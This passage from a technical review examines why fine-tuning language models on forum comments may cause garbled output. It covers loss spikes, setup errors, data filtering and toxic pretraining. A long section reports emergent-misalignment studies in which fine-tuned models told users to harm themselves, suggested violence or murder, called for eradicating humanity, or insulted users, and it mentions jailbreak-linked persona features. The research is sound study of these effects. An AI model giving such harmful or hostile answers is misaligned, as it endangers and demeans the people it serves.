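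Developers mostly respond to spikes without establishing their cause. The K2-V2 team ignored narrow spikes, which often correct themselves, and returned to an earlier checkpoint only after wide ones, which sometimes lowered benchmark scores. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant Group's report on its Ling models, attributes spikes to specific combinations of data and optimizer state, and sometimes to faulty hardware. After a wide spike, the Ling system skips the update, saves the data and tries the step again. If the spike returns, it lowers the learning rate for that step.

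### The precision study

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues reported a closer test of the bad-batch explanation. They pretrained models with 28 million to 1.4 billion parameters at deliberately high learning rates, which produce spikes like those in larger models.

During a fast spike, a few tokens had losses above 100. Excluding as little as 0.2 percent of tokens from the loss removed the major spikes, but the model then learned less well. Skipping whole batches with extreme losses and restoring an earlier optimizer state only postponed the next spike.

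The text behind the worst prediction in one spike was harmless. The model had to complete the word "Commandery" in a sentence about a war commemoration, but it gave almost all the probability to "ible" as the next token, which produced a loss of 610. When the researchers replaced "Command" with a comma, the loss fell to 12.7. No ordinary rare word produces a loss of 610, so the model must already have been in a bad state. A small change to the architecture, adding trainable scaling factors to the layers that keep internal values in range, prevented these fast spikes in all five pairs of runs compared.

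Models with that change could still fail late in training because of rounding errors. Over time, Adam can make all of a model's logits drift in the same direction. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding a constant $c$ to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+c}}=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

But training usually uses bfloat16, a compact number format that becomes coarser as numbers grow. Neighbouring values are about 0.06 apart near 10 and 4 apart near 700. Logits of 700.2 and 700.9 both become 700, so the difference between the two tokens is lost. Chen and colleagues varied the precision of the final layer in their 28-million-parameter models. Models that stored and computed this layer in bfloat16 failed first, followed by those that kept a more precise copy of its weights. All five runs that used 32-bit numbers throughout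 the layer remained stable.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

All this evidence about spikes comes from pretraining, and none of it measures garbled output. The rounding failure is unlikely to explain a quick collapse. It appeared in models trained on about 570 tokens per parameter at a learning rate of 0.1. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on a few thousand comments uses far less than one token per parameter and a learning rate thousands of times lower.

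*Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) describes a large rise in training loss during the first few steps of fine-tuning, especially at higher learning rates. The loss later fell below its starting point, and the higher rates were still worth using because they led to a lower final loss. An early jump therefore doesn't mean that a run has failed. GPT-4o's incoherence appeared just as early, but changing the batch size or learning rate only changed how soon it appeared, so poorly chosen settings are unlikely to fully explain it.

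Models can also recover from spikes during continual pretraining without intervention. *BioMatrix* (2026) reports brief spikes when training models on a mixture of text, biological sequences and molecular structures. The researchers suspect that occasional batches from this mixture caused them. Checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike had almost the same loss on held-out data, so the spikes seem to have done no lasting harm.

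Sufficiently bad data can still ruin a training run that was going well. *Reactive Optimizers* (2026) reports on a small image classifier whose training included four stretches of random images with random labels. The first two stretches lowered its test accuracy by 50 and 66 points. The classifier used an optimizer that could change its own rules during training, but accuracy fell about as much with conventional optimizers. The paper also notes that gradient clipping, which limits the gradient norm, doesn't generally protect against wrong labels. Clipping can make an update smaller, but it can't correct the update's direction. Forum comments are much less extreme than random labels, though, and the experiment measured an image model's accuracy, not the fluency of text.

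### Mistakes that look like bad data

Some mistakes in setting up a fine-tuning run lead to the same kinds of output that people blame on bad comments.

Chat models learn from conversations in a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is. If the fine-tuning script and the chat program use different templates, the fine-tuned model receives the user's question in a form it hasn't learned to answer. It may extend the question, write both sides of a conversation or drift to another subject. Unsuitable prompts can confuse an undamaged model too. *Every FLOP Counts* notes that Qwen2-7B, before any chat training, didn't attempt the task for 12.19 percent of the problems in a coding test. The Ling team addressed this by stating the task more clearly in the prompt.

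A chat program normally stops when the model produces an end-of-text token, which marks the end of its reply. If the training examples lack this token, or the script excludes it from the loss, fine-tuning doesn't train the model to stop. A common cause of the exclusion is using the same token to pad short examples to equal length, because scripts usually exclude padding from the loss. The model might then answer a question about a stripped screw correctly, but continue with "Edit: thanks everyone", a second person's advice and finally a loop. An answer that starts well and deteriorates only after its natural end suggests this mistake.

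If the loss covers the user's post as well as the comment, the model also learns to write like the person asking. With a post of 200 tokens and a comment of 20, about 91 percent of the tokens in the loss come from the post. The model may then respond to a question with "Same problem here, did you ever fix it?" This mistake is less likely to cause gibberish, because the posts are mostly readable, and Chatterjee and colleagues found that giving prompt tokens some weight could improve scores.

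**Setting the learning rate too high** is the most likely of the four mistakes to cause real collapse, because it can damage the model whatever the text. People can easily do this by copying a rate from a LoRA recipe into full fine-tuning. In experiments by Xing and colleagues, training Llama-3 on long, ignored posts at ten times the usual rate lowered its RULER score more than training it on viral junk at the usual rate.

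Large teams make comparable mistakes. The K2-V2 researchers chose an unsuitable value for a setting that helps the model track token positions, and the model did worse on long texts until they corrected it. They attribute unstable scores on a maths test partly to changes in answer format that the scoring program couldn't handle. When the Ling team moved training to different chips, the loss behaved differently even though the basic operations had passed their checks. The causes included errors in communication between chips and in calculating some gradients. In all these cases, someone who looked only at the scores or the loss could have blamed the data.

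### How to find the cause

The quickest check, which requires no training, is to print one training example exactly as the model receives it, including the special tokens, and mark every token that counts towards the loss. In a standard setup, only the reply and its end token should be marked. The layout of the example should also match that of a prompt printed from the chat program. Any error here would also make the tests below unreliable, so it should be fixed first.

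Each test changes one thing and leaves the rest of the run alone.

| Test | If the model still collapses | If it no longer collapses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Train on clean replies of similar length | The settings or the code are at fault | The comments contribute, although better settings might have coped with them |
| Shuffle the same comments | The cause is the settings or something common throughout the comments | The failure depended on which batches reached the model in which state |
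| Use a tenth of the learning rate | Suspect the format or widespread bad replies | The rate was too high for this text |
| Return to a checkpoint from before the failure and skip the batches that led up to it | The model was already unstable, or similar text is common elsewhere | Those batches triggered the failure |

If failure is partly random, one successful rerun is weak evidence that a change fixed the problem. At BERT's failure rate on RTE, an unchanged run would succeed 52 percent of the time, and five unchanged runs would all succeed only about 4 percent of the time. Five seeds per test is therefore a reasonable minimum for a run that fails about half the time.

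The choice of clean data also affects the result. Answers that the model wrote itself are easy to train on, so the model may avoid collapse under settings that would ruin it with any human text. Good answers from the same forum are a fairer comparison. Testing both would show how much of the damage comes from unfamiliar wording.

Lowering the learning rate can appear to solve the problem when the model has only learned less. The two models should be compared at the same training loss, which the slower run needs more steps to reach. If the weights are stored in bfloat16, some updates may also be lost to rounding. A weight of 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so an update of 0.00002, typical at a learning rate of 2×10⁻⁵, leaves it unchanged. *K2-V2* suggests a similar limit, because the overall size of the model's weights stopped changing once the rate fell below 1.5×10⁻⁶. A model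 whose weights hardly move will stay fluent, but it will learn little from good comments.

Researchers can inspect the batches before a failure only if the training program saves each batch's text, loss and gradient norm. Walsh and colleagues often saw the gradient norm jump before the loss did, but *K2-Horizon* found that the gradient norm gave a warning only in the last ten steps before a spike. A fine-tuning run that fails within ten steps may end before anyone can react, so the saved text is more useful than a live alarm.

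Researchers can count repeated strings, deletion markers, empty replies and text in the wrong language in the batches just before the failure and in randomly chosen earlier batches. If these are much more common just before the failure, researchers can remove them from the whole dataset and train again with the data in several different orders. If the failure then only moves to a later step, as it did when Chen and colleagues skipped batches, the training settings are the more likely cause.

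## The view that models tolerate bad text and can gain from it

Developers have trained models on tweets, Reddit posts and even 4chan threads, and the models still produced readable text. If toxic or messy text usually broke models, most of these runs should have failed. Some pretraining experiments also suggest that removing bad text can make a model worse.

### Fine-tuning on tweets

*When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) studied how well people and software can detect AI-written tweets when the model has been fine-tuned on real ones. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-1B on 800 or 2,000 tweets about random subjects, making five passes through the data. No run cost more than 26 dollars.

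Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o wrote tweets that were too long and had far too many emojis, and a classifier trained to detect them distinguished them from human tweets with 99.9 percent accuracy. After fine-tuning on 2,000 tweets, most of these differences disappeared and the classifier's accuracy fell to 71.6 percent. Human readers' accuracy fell from 61.2 to 53.9 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For all four models, the larger training set made the output harder for the classifier to detect.

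The experiment didn't measure incoherence, but the classifier's accuracy puts a rough limit on it. Suppose a share $f$ of the model's tweets were garbled, and the classifier caught all of those but couldn't tell the rest from human tweets. With equal numbers of human and AI tweets, its accuracy would be $(1+f)/2$, so 71.6 percent accuracy would mean 43 percent of the model's tweets were garbled. The classifier probably also used subtler clues, so the true share would be lower. GPT-4o therefore didn't collapse in the strict sense, although some garbling could have gone unnoticed.

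This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4o became partly incoherent after training on a few hundred human-written examples. People wrote these tweets too, and GPT-4o trained on 2,000 of them five times over. The prompts may explain the difference. Each one asked for a tweet in a casual style and described its topic and stance. GPT-4o had written that description from the tweet itself, so every tweet was on topic, and any informal wording was what the prompt had asked for. Dawkins and colleagues also tested the models with the same kind of prompt, so the results don't show whether GPT-4o could still answer an ordinary question.

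Pazzaglia, Vendetti and colleagues (2025), in *Passing the Turing Test in Political Discourse*, used data much closer to a scraped thread. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on comments and replies from 16 subreddits, many of them political or devoted to conspiracy theories. When the prompt included the post's title and subreddit, raters gave the model's replies 3.87 out of 5 for credibility, compared with 3.71 for real replies. But only 16 people rated replies to just ten comments, and the paper gives two learning rates for the training, one ten times the other. The study is therefore weak evidence that a model stays fluent after training on hostile argument.

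### Training on 4chan, Reddit and toxic comments

The best-known model of this kind is GPT-4chan. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on 134.5 million posts from /pol/, a 4chan board notorious for racism and conspiracy theories. Mellor (2022) reported in *This breaches every principle of human research ethics* that ten bots running the model then posted 30,000 times over two 24-hour periods, about a tenth of everything on the board. The posts were toxic and responded to what others had written. Some users suspected that a government agent or a team of people was writing them.

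Empty posts eventually revealed the bots. Real users often post a picture without any text, and the model had learned to leave out the text but couldn't add a picture. Anyone who saw only those posts might have thought the model had collapsed, but it was faithfully copying its training data.

Kilcher also said that training on 4chan had made the model more truthful, because it beat GPT-J and GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. An analysis in The Gradient (2022) gives a more mundane explanation. All three models did worse than random guessing on the multiple-choice version, so GPT-4chan could have improved its score by losing some misconceptions and answering more randomly. The version with written answers counts a true but irrelevant reply as truthful, which favours a model that gives off-topic answers.

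A later remake had the opposite result. frzr-labs made *Yotsuba* by continuing the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B on over 2 million /pol/ threads, and the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 56.3 to 48.5. Its score on the MMLU exam fell only from 74.3 to 72.4, but its score on competition maths fell from 36.3 to 27.8. The model consistently reproduced the board's slang and formatting. The developers suspect that threads with missing images made some of its output less coherent, but they give no measurements.

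In *The Moltbook Files*, Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with LoRA on 232,000 posts from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site where AI agents write the posts, and separately on a Reddit sample of the same size. Training ranged from light (LoRA rank 64, one pass over the data) to heavy (rank 256, three passes). A judge model scored the coherence of the fine-tuned models' answers out of 100.

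| Training | TruthfulQA, Reddit | TruthfulQA, Moltbook | Coherence, Reddit | Coherence, Moltbook |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 36.6 | 36.6 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| Light | 20.9 | 23.1 | 98.8 | 96.9 |
| Medium | 21.3 | 21.2 | 89.4 | 88.8 |
| Heavy | 21.4 | 18.7 | 90.0 | 94.4 |

Light training on Reddit posts cut the TruthfulQA score by over 40 percent but hardly affected coherence, the clearest case of a model getting worse at answering questions while still writing readable text. Heavier training reduced coherence somewhat, and the scores varied a lot (the standard deviation for medium training on Reddit was 21), so a few answers may have been very poor. The AI-written posts did about as much harm as the human ones, which suggests that human authorship isn't the main problem, but the AI-written posts may have been unfamiliar to Qwen too.

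An older experiment isolated toxicity more cleanly. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments from news sites, using only those that a toxicity score placed above 0.8 out of 1. They then subtracted the change that this training had made to the weights:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{toxic}}-\theta_{\text{original}})$$

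Here $\lambda$ sets how much of the change to subtract. For comparison, they also trained the model on non-toxic comments and tried gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training updates to make the toxic comments less probable.

| Model | Toxic outputs | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Trained on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Trained on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
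| Toxic change subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0% | over 10 billion |

Training GPT-2 on toxic comments made it about twelve times as likely to write something toxic, but hardly affected its predictions of ordinary prose. Training on non-toxic comments harmed those predictions slightly more. Using gradient ascent to push GPT-2 away from toxic text did far more damage. Perplexity can miss garbled output, as explained earlier, but the resulting model couldn't have written sentences. The toxic comments were also useful, because subtracting their effect produced a less toxic model than training on non-toxic comments did.

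Each of these datasets was consistent in some way, with one site's conventions, one style or one level of toxicity. A model can lower its loss on such data by learning that pattern, without having to write less grammatically.

### Pretraining on unfiltered web pages

Developers usually filter web pages heavily before pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, published in May 2026, tests whether they need to. The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of the sample.

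| Filter | Rule | Share of tokens kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stop words | At least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4% |
| Repetition | Not too many repeated lines or phrases | 45.3% |
| English | A classifier identifies the page as English | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb | All of the above and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb, then removal of duplicates and a quality classifier | 2.1% |

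They trained new models of different sizes on each version, often with many passes through the data, and measured the loss on three collections of clean text. A model with 15 million parameters did worse when trained on the unfiltered sample than on most of the filtered ones, however long it trained. Models with 330 million parameters or more did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered ones, given enough training. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results when the researchers increased the filtered data to 100 million tokens.

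The researchers then deliberately added junk. Random strings of letters arranged like words hurt small models, but the damage shrank as the models grew, and a 20 percent addition even helped slightly. The researchers also tried adding extra web pages with their words in random order. At 330 million parameters, models trained with this scrambled text eventually did better than those trained on the original sample alone, except with the largest addition, which was eight times the size of the sample. That model was still improving when training ended. Scrambled pages still show which words belong together, such as "France" and "Paris". The researchers suspect that large models can process junk in parts of the network that don't interfere with good text, while small models lack the capacity.

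*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* doesn't extend this tolerance to false answers. The researchers expect a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" to learn exactly that. They give a simple model of when a filter helps. Suppose that a share $p$ of the relevant training examples gives the right answer, and that the filter keeps a share $a$ of the right examples and $b$ of the wrong ones. The share of right answers after filtering is

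$$p'=\frac{pa}{pa+(1-p)b}$$

Filtering helps more when errors are common. A filter that keeps all the right answers and half the wrong ones raises $p$ from 0.60 to 0.75, but only from 0.95 to 0.97. In the four exam subjects the researchers checked, web pages that supported the right answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least twelve to one, so filtering could do little to improve the data. It could help much more on a forum full of bad advice.

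Filtering still makes sense at the scale of real pretraining. The researchers estimate that training on the full archive of 240 trillion tokens would give better results than training on the RefinedWeb version only with about $10^{30}$ operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Developers with less computing power can't train on everything, so they benefit from selecting better text. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), Gemma 3 models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did significantly better on eight tasks than models trained on a random selection.

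### Pretraining on toxic posts

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, asked whether training on toxic text could make a model easier to detoxify later. They pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of cleaned web text plus varying amounts of 4chan posts, from none to 25 percent of the data. General ability barely changed, with the average score on eight benchmarks falling from 52 percent without 4chan posts to 51 percent with the largest share. No model scored above 33 percent on MMLU.

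Their explanation is geometric. A network has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. For a concept with direction $v_i$, a vector of length 1, they define entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

$$E_i=\max_{j\neq i}\,|v_i\cdot v_j|$$

In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a rare concept became less entangled with other concepts as it became more common in the data. If toxicity behaves the same way, a model trained on more toxic text should have a clearer direction for it, and developers should be able to suppress that direction with less damage to everything else. In Olmo-1B, simple classifiers applied to the model's internal values detected toxic statements more accurately after the model was trained on data containing 25 percent 4chan posts, but only by about 1 percentage point on average.

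Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's activations away from the toxic direction while it writes. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table compares the model trained without 4chan posts with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan posts. The toxicity score runs from 0 to 100 and rates the models' continuations of prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

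| Treatment | Toxicity, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model trained on 4chan posts was more toxic at first and less toxic after every treatment. Weak steering supports the theory best, since it removed two thirds of the toxicity with almost no downside. Strong steering removed nearly all of it but almost doubled the model's perplexity, so some of that output may have been hard to read. The benefit was under 2 points with SFT, the method most people would use to fine-tune a model. Steering also became less effective once the share of 4chan posts rose above 10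 percent.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) draws a compatible conclusion from a different experiment, in which adding documents about well-behaved AI systems improved models more than removing discussion of badly behaved ones. It still recommends filtering out especially harmful material in some cases.

### Why fine-tuning may be less forgiving

The two pretraining studies are the strongest evidence that bad text can be useful, but there are several reasons to doubt that their results apply to a few thousand scraped comments.

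A single bad example has much more influence in fine-tuning than in pretraining. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* used batches of 524,288 tokens, so a 50-token insult would account for about one ten-thousandth of the loss in its batch. In a fine-tuning batch of 64 replies of that length, it would account for one sixty-fourth, or about 160 times as much. A short run also has few later batches to correct a bad update. The web-page experiments also suggest that short runs tolerate bad text less well, because the unfiltered sample gave the worst results in brief training and overtook the filtered versions only after much more training. A large pretrained model may learn to separate good text from bad faster than the models trained from scratch in those experiments, but nobody has shown that it can do so within a hundred steps.

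Scraped replies also give the model fewer cues about whether good or bad text comes next. A 4chan thread is recognisable from its first few lines, so a model can learn to write toxic text there and ordinary text elsewhere. In the sourdough thread, the good answer and the insult follow the same post. Similarly, in the experiment with scrambled pages, a model trained with twice as much scrambled text as normal text predicted whole documents better than one trained without scrambled text, but it lost that advantage on the first word, where nothing yet showed whether the page was scrambled.

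Finally, the order of training differs. Li and colleagues added toxic posts before the model had any abilities to lose, then applied their treatments. Someone who fine-tunes a chat model on comments adds the bad text last, with nothing afterwards to correct it. The Twitter/X experiments by Xing and colleagues suggest that the order matters, since even instruction tuning after the bad text only partly repaired the damage.

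The successful fine-tuning runs avoid some of these objections, but most of them used far more text than a typical hobby project. The tweet experiment was small enough to be comparable to one, but its prompts specified the kind of text to write. Comments that switch between advice, jokes and insults without warning may be harder to learn from than uniformly toxic ones. No one seems to have tested this directly by comparing the two at the same size and learning rate.

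## Whether hostile content adds harm beyond its unfamiliar wording

A comment such as "Try reading literally any guide, genius" is hostile, but it is also worded in a way that a polite chat model would hardly ever write. If a model collapses after training on thousands of comments like this, either property could be responsible. Deleting the insults from the training data should be enough if hostility is the cause, but if the cause is unfamiliar wording, friendly answers from strangers are a risk too.

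### Emergent misalignment

The most relevant research is on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly more generally. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. When people asked the model about other subjects, it sometimes told them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or called for eradicating humanity.

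GPT-4o became misaligned when trained on insecure code, but not when trained on secure code or on the same insecure code requested by the user for teaching. The wording of the code alone therefore can't explain the misalignment. The teaching control isn't perfect, though, because a request for insecure code also makes insecure code a more likely reply.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on the insecure code and suggests instead that this undid much of the model's training as a polite assistant. The fine-tuned model sounded warmer and more human. When a user who described herself as Muslim asked about God, it answered partly in the first person, as a Muslim. It also often returned empty replies, one symptom of collapse, but the post gives no rate.

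Owain Evans, one of the original researchers, replied that all the fine-tuned models were less coherent than GPT-4o, including those trained on secure code. The secure-code models had lost coherence without turning malicious, and the replication team accepts that this is a problem for its explanation.

### The toxic persona feature

OpenAI's researchers looked inside GPT-4o to find out what had changed. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal values into a small number of components. If $h$ is the list of values in GPT-4o's middle layer at one token, the autoencoder approximates it as

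$$h \approx \sum_i a_i d_i$$

where each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and $a_i$ is how active that feature is. The autoencoder has 2.1 million features, of which only 64 are active at any one token. The researchers searched for features that cause misalignment in three steps:

1. They gave the same 44 prompts to the original model and to nine misaligned versions, then ranked the features by how much their average activity had risen.
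2. They steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features, changing $h$ to $h + s\,d_i$ at every token.
3. For the 40 features with the strongest effect, they tried a range of strengths $s$ and kept the highest one that left no more than 10 percent of answers incoherent.

The researchers focused on the ten features with the most control over misalignment and named the strongest one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, this feature is most active in quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats, it responds to offensive passages and to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules. Steering GPT-4o towards the feature made the model answer like a comically evil character and raised its misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent. Steering misaligned models away from it reduced their misalignment.

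Some of the other nine features are closer to the tone of a Reddit thread. One represents snarky reviews, and steering with it produced a misalignment score of only 6 percent. Another represents sarcasm in fiction, and steering with it made 59 percent of answers satirical or absurd, compared with 1 percent for the toxic persona. The study's looser incoherence score counts such answers as incoherent, although they may be fluent.

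The toxic persona was not very active in the models that became incoherent after training on human-written data, so it probably didn't cause the incoherence. The same study also shows that bad content can change a model without any unfamiliar wording. In one experiment, OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini wrote its own answers, received a reward when they were wrong, and also became misaligned. Later versions of the model were also more incoherent, so training a model on its own words doesn't guarantee that it stays coherent.

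### Harmful advice in fluent English

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, aimed to make misaligned models that still write clearly. They replaced the insecure code with harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports and personal finance, written by language models in the style of an ordinary helpful answer. The table compares the results, using the usual coherence cut-off of 50.

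| Training data and model | Misaligned answers | Coherent answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insecure code, Qwen-Coder-32B | 6% | 67% |
| Harmful advice, best result | 40% | 99% |
| Harmful advice, Llama-1B | up to 9% | 95% |
| Harmful advice, Qwen-14B, full fine-tuning | up to 36% | over 98% |
| Harmful advice, Qwen-14B, one rank-1 LoRA adapter | 9.5% to 21.5% | over 99.5% |

The models gave bad advice on subjects well outside their training data. For example, one trained on bad medical advice might tell someone to start a pyramid scheme or murder their husband. Making the training answers worse also increased misalignment. Medical data with advice to eat a rusty nail had a stronger effect than data with mistaken advice to take iron supplements.

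A commenter on the post objected that the new training data is much closer to the test questions than the code was, since both consist of people asking for advice in English, and that the numbers therefore overstate how widely the misalignment has spread. Turner and colleagues replied that going from vitamins to murder is still a large jump. The insecure-code model often answered unrelated questions with code, so switching to advice could also have improved coherence just by matching the format of the test. The advice was harmful but not rude, so this experiment is better evidence about bad content than about insults.

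Coherence held up less well in a broader test. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models with LoRA on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them on 3,202 questions about eight kinds of bad behaviour. If $r$ is the rate of a bad behaviour before fine-tuning and $r'$ the rate afterwards, their measure is

$$\Delta = \frac{r'-r}{1-r}$$

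so 0 means no change and 1 means that the model behaves badly every time. The next table gives averages over all the datasets.

| Model | Increase in misalignment ($\Delta$) | Change in coherent answers (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | −23.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | −11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 | −26.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 | −14.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | −16.7 |
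| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 | −12.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | −0.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | −0.1 |

The rank correlation between misalignment and loss of coherence is 0.69 across all eight models, but only 0.26 without the two newest, which barely changed on either measure. Domingues and colleagues conclude that the loss of coherence is a side effect of fine-tuning rather than a sign of misalignment. They also suggest that Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because LoRA reached only part of its unusual architecture, so its result may not mean that newer models are safe from bad data.

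### Swearing and scatology

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, by the pseudonymous researcher megasilverfist, addresses the question more directly because it changed the tone of answers while trying to keep their facts the same. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote short explanations of Wikipedia topics, and a second model rewrote them with frequent swearing. Two models then rejected any rewrites that insulted the reader, demeaned a group of people or added speculation, leaving about 2,000. The researcher fine-tuned one copy of Llama on these and another on the plain explanations.

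The first copy swore constantly and was often rude to users, even though the filter was meant to remove insults aimed at the reader. When someone said they were bored, it asked, "What kind of shit are you bored with, exactly?", then called the user a name and offered to help. The judge model scored this answer 0 out of 100 for alignment, even though it had been told that swearing was acceptable. The researcher read the 75 lowest-scoring answers, of which only 10 seemed clearly malicious and another 2 merely selfish. The copy trained on plain explanations gave no malicious answers.

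The swearing model was also less coherent, though it rarely produced complete nonsense. When offered a wish, it once asked for a working clone of every human, to be ready within a year or two. The researcher thought the answers all sounded like a person who swears a lot, and found some of them unpleasant but few of them evil.

The control does not isolate the effect of profanity, because Llama wrote the plain explanations and another model wrote the profane versions. The profane data was therefore both cruder and less familiar to Llama, and either difference could have lowered coherence. Training a third copy on polite rewrites by the second model would have helped to separate the two effects.

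The swear words may also affect the rest of an answer as the model writes it. Once one appears, a ruder or stranger continuation becomes more likely, whatever else fine-tuning has changed. The researcher proposed testing this by having the original Llama continue the profane model's answers from the first swear word. In a follow-up, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, megasilverfist reports that the internal changes behind emergent misalignment fall into distinct clusters. One commenter asked whether they might instead form a continuum.

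In a smaller experiment, an independent researcher fine-tuned GPT-4.1-nano for three passes on 200 harmless questions with scatological answers written by Claude. For example, the model learned to mention dog mess when asked what someone might find on a pavement. Domingues and colleagues later included this dataset in their collection. The researcher then collected 200 responses to each of eight unrelated questions. Most were harmless, but a few involved hacking into government systems or told the user to mix household cleaning products, which can produce toxic gas.

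Critics pointed out that the average effect was small, and that fine-tuning on harmless data can also make 1 or 2 percent of answers to these questions misaligned. The researcher then trained a control model on ordinary answers to the same questions, and it gave fewer harmful responses. But the starting loss was about 6 on the scatological answers and about 3 on the ordinary ones. These losses correspond to typical token probabilities of roughly 0.25 and 5 percent. Both losses ended near 1, so the model had to change more to fit the scatological data.

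According to one commenter, the datasets that cause emergent misalignment seem to be the ones that would surprise the model most. Unpopular tastes in art cause it, for example, while secure code and popular tastes do not. Another commenter tested a similar idea by rewriting the scatological answers in mystical language, so that the farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilising itself. The starting loss rose to about 7, but the model became less misaligned than with the original answers. Surprise therefore doesn't seem to be the only factor, although this was one informal run. The original experiment also provides little evidence about garbling, because the researcher discarded every response with a coherence score of 50 or less.

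### Hostile comments from real people

Language models wrote the training answers in the experiments on harmful advice, swearing and scatology. An earlier study, *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Noisy Data for Political Argument Generation and Post Guidance* (Churina and Jaidka, 2024), fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on real political posts from Twitter and Reddit. Among posts that gave reasons for an opinion, 20.6 percent of those from Twitter and 14.8 percent of those from Reddit were labeled uncivil in the dataset.

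The fine-tuned models were about as toxic as their training data. An automatic tool scored toxicity from 0 to 1. The Reddit posts averaged 0.180, and the output of the model trained on them averaged 0.210. For Twitter and Reddit together, the averages were 0.187 for the posts and 0.176 for the model's output. The Reddit model wrote a conversational paragraph about geeks who learn to solve their own problems. The model trained on both sites began one post with "I canot!" and accused other users of being Russian bots. Many real tweets look much the same, though a judge might call the output garbled.

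Churina and Jaidka measured toxicity and the quality of discussion, including respect and curiosity, but not incoherence. They also prepared a version of the data without uncivil posts. Fine-tuning on it could have shown what hostility adds, but they report only prompting results for that version.

*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used a much higher concentration of hostile text. It fine-tuned Qwen-2-7B on 24,000 replies from Change My View, a subreddit where people invite others to challenge their opinions, and kept only replies that were both persuasive and toxic. Some training prompts asked for a mean reply. Four of the five versions of this request made the model less hostile on ordinary prompts than a model trained without the request and given only a safety instruction during testing.

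The target text was the same in every version, so its wording alone didn't determine how much hostility the model learned. But asking for a mean reply also makes mean words less surprising, so training on them changes the model less. The requests that drew the most hostility from the model before fine-tuning tended to work best at limiting what it learned, with a correlation of 0.69. This is consistent with harm from the hostile content itself, but also with harm from unfamiliar wording alone. Wichers and colleagues scored the replies for harassment and persuasiveness, so they could have missed occasional garbling.

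These results, along with the toxic news comments that left GPT-2's predictions of ordinary prose almost unchanged, suggest that hostile data can change a model's character while its sentences stay fluent. The secure-code models lost coherence without becoming malicious. Toxicity and incoherence can therefore occur separately, so a rise in one is weak evidence of a rise in the other. Hostility may still make garbling worse when the wording is already unfamiliar. No one seems to have tested this by comparing hostile and polite comments that were equally hard for the model to predict.

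### An experiment that would separate the two

The missing experiment would pair both hostile and polite content with both human and model wording, while keeping the advice the same. The four kinds of target text might look like these invented replies to the sourdough question.

| Wording | Polite | Hostile |
| --- | --- | --- |
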